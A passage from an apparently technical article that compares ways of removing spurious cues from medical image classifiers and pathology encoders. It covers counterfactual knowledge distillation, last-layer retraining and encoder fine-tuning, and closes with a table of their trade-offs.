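Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues propose, works without group labels or a suspected cue. An image generator changes each training picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, who may be a person, then decides whether the relevant feature has really changed. If the generator changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by strengthening the copyright tag, the teacher says that the person still isn't smiling. The altered picture is added to the training data with the label "not smiling", where it counters the cue as a real picture of an unsmiling person with a copyright tag would. The classifier is then retrained, and the process repeats.

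CFKD had the best score on four of the five tasks, even though the other repairs for known cues received perfect group labels. It also worked when the training data contained no contrary cases, where DFR has nothing to balance. It can do this because the teacher supplies information that the data lack.

In most of the experiments, however, the teacher was a second network that had learned from data without the spurious correlation. Anyone with such data could train the classifier on them directly, so these results show what CFKD can achieve with an excellent teacher. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation between cue and label. The human improved the classifier, while a teacher who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The method also needs a good image generator. On Camelyon, three older generators left accuracy unchanged or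 made it worse.

All of the Camelyon results above come from a small network trained from scratch. Bender and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on the frozen pathology encoder UNI, which is closer to how people use foundation models. The classifier scored 70.6 without repair, 73.6 with DFR and 75.2 with CFKD. These gains are much smaller than the small network's, where DFR added 16.6 points and CFKD 23.4, perhaps partly because UNI started from a higher score. With DFR, the classifier on UNI scored slightly higher than the small network (73.6 against 71.9), but with CFKD it scored lower (75.2 against 78.7). UNI groups Camelyon patches more by hospital than by tissue, and correcting the classifier doesn't change how the encoder groups them.

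In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender again found that CFKD was the most consistently effective method. They made the conditions hard by using little data and keeping the same strong cue in the data used to choose settings. They also ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred from clusters of heatmaps. The test is realistic, but it isn't independent, since both helped to develop CFKD. They cite independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the leading repairs.

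### Choosing between them

| Repair | Access to the encoder | Knowledge of the cue | Tasks served | Risk of deleting useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning feature maps | Internal layers | What it is, and which maps respond to it | Potentially all; tested on one | High for tasks that need the cue, or if too many maps go |
| Blurring the input | None | That it consists of fine detail | All that use the blurred images | High for very small defects |
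| Fine-tuning on matched images | All the weights | Which conditions vary, with images of the same tissue in each | Many; tested on dozens | Moderate; some tasks got worse |
| ComBat | Outputs only | The hospital each slide came from | All that use the corrected data | High when hospital and diagnosis coincide |
| Last-layer retraining | Outputs only | Group labels | One | Low, but it discards labelled examples |
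| Projection | Outputs or an internal layer | Labels for the cue | One | High if cue and core feature overlap |
| Counterexamples | Gradients through the encoder | None in advance, but a teacher must know the task | One | Low with a good teacher |

The repairs at the top of the table are attractive mainly because each one serves many tasks, but they save the most work for classifiers that haven't been built yet. Changing an encoder changes the numbers it produces, so a hospital that already runs ten classifiers on it would have to refit and recheck all ten.

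A developer could also combine the two approaches. Fine-tuning an encoder to ignore scanners should reduce the number of contrary cases that each classifier needs. The developer could then use balanced data or counterexamples for cues that the encoder has to keep, such as follicle size. These studies don't test this combination. A simple test would be to repeat the UNI experiment with an encoder before and after SPECTRA, each with and without last-layer retraining. If most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning alone, hospitals would have much less need to collect group labels for every new task.
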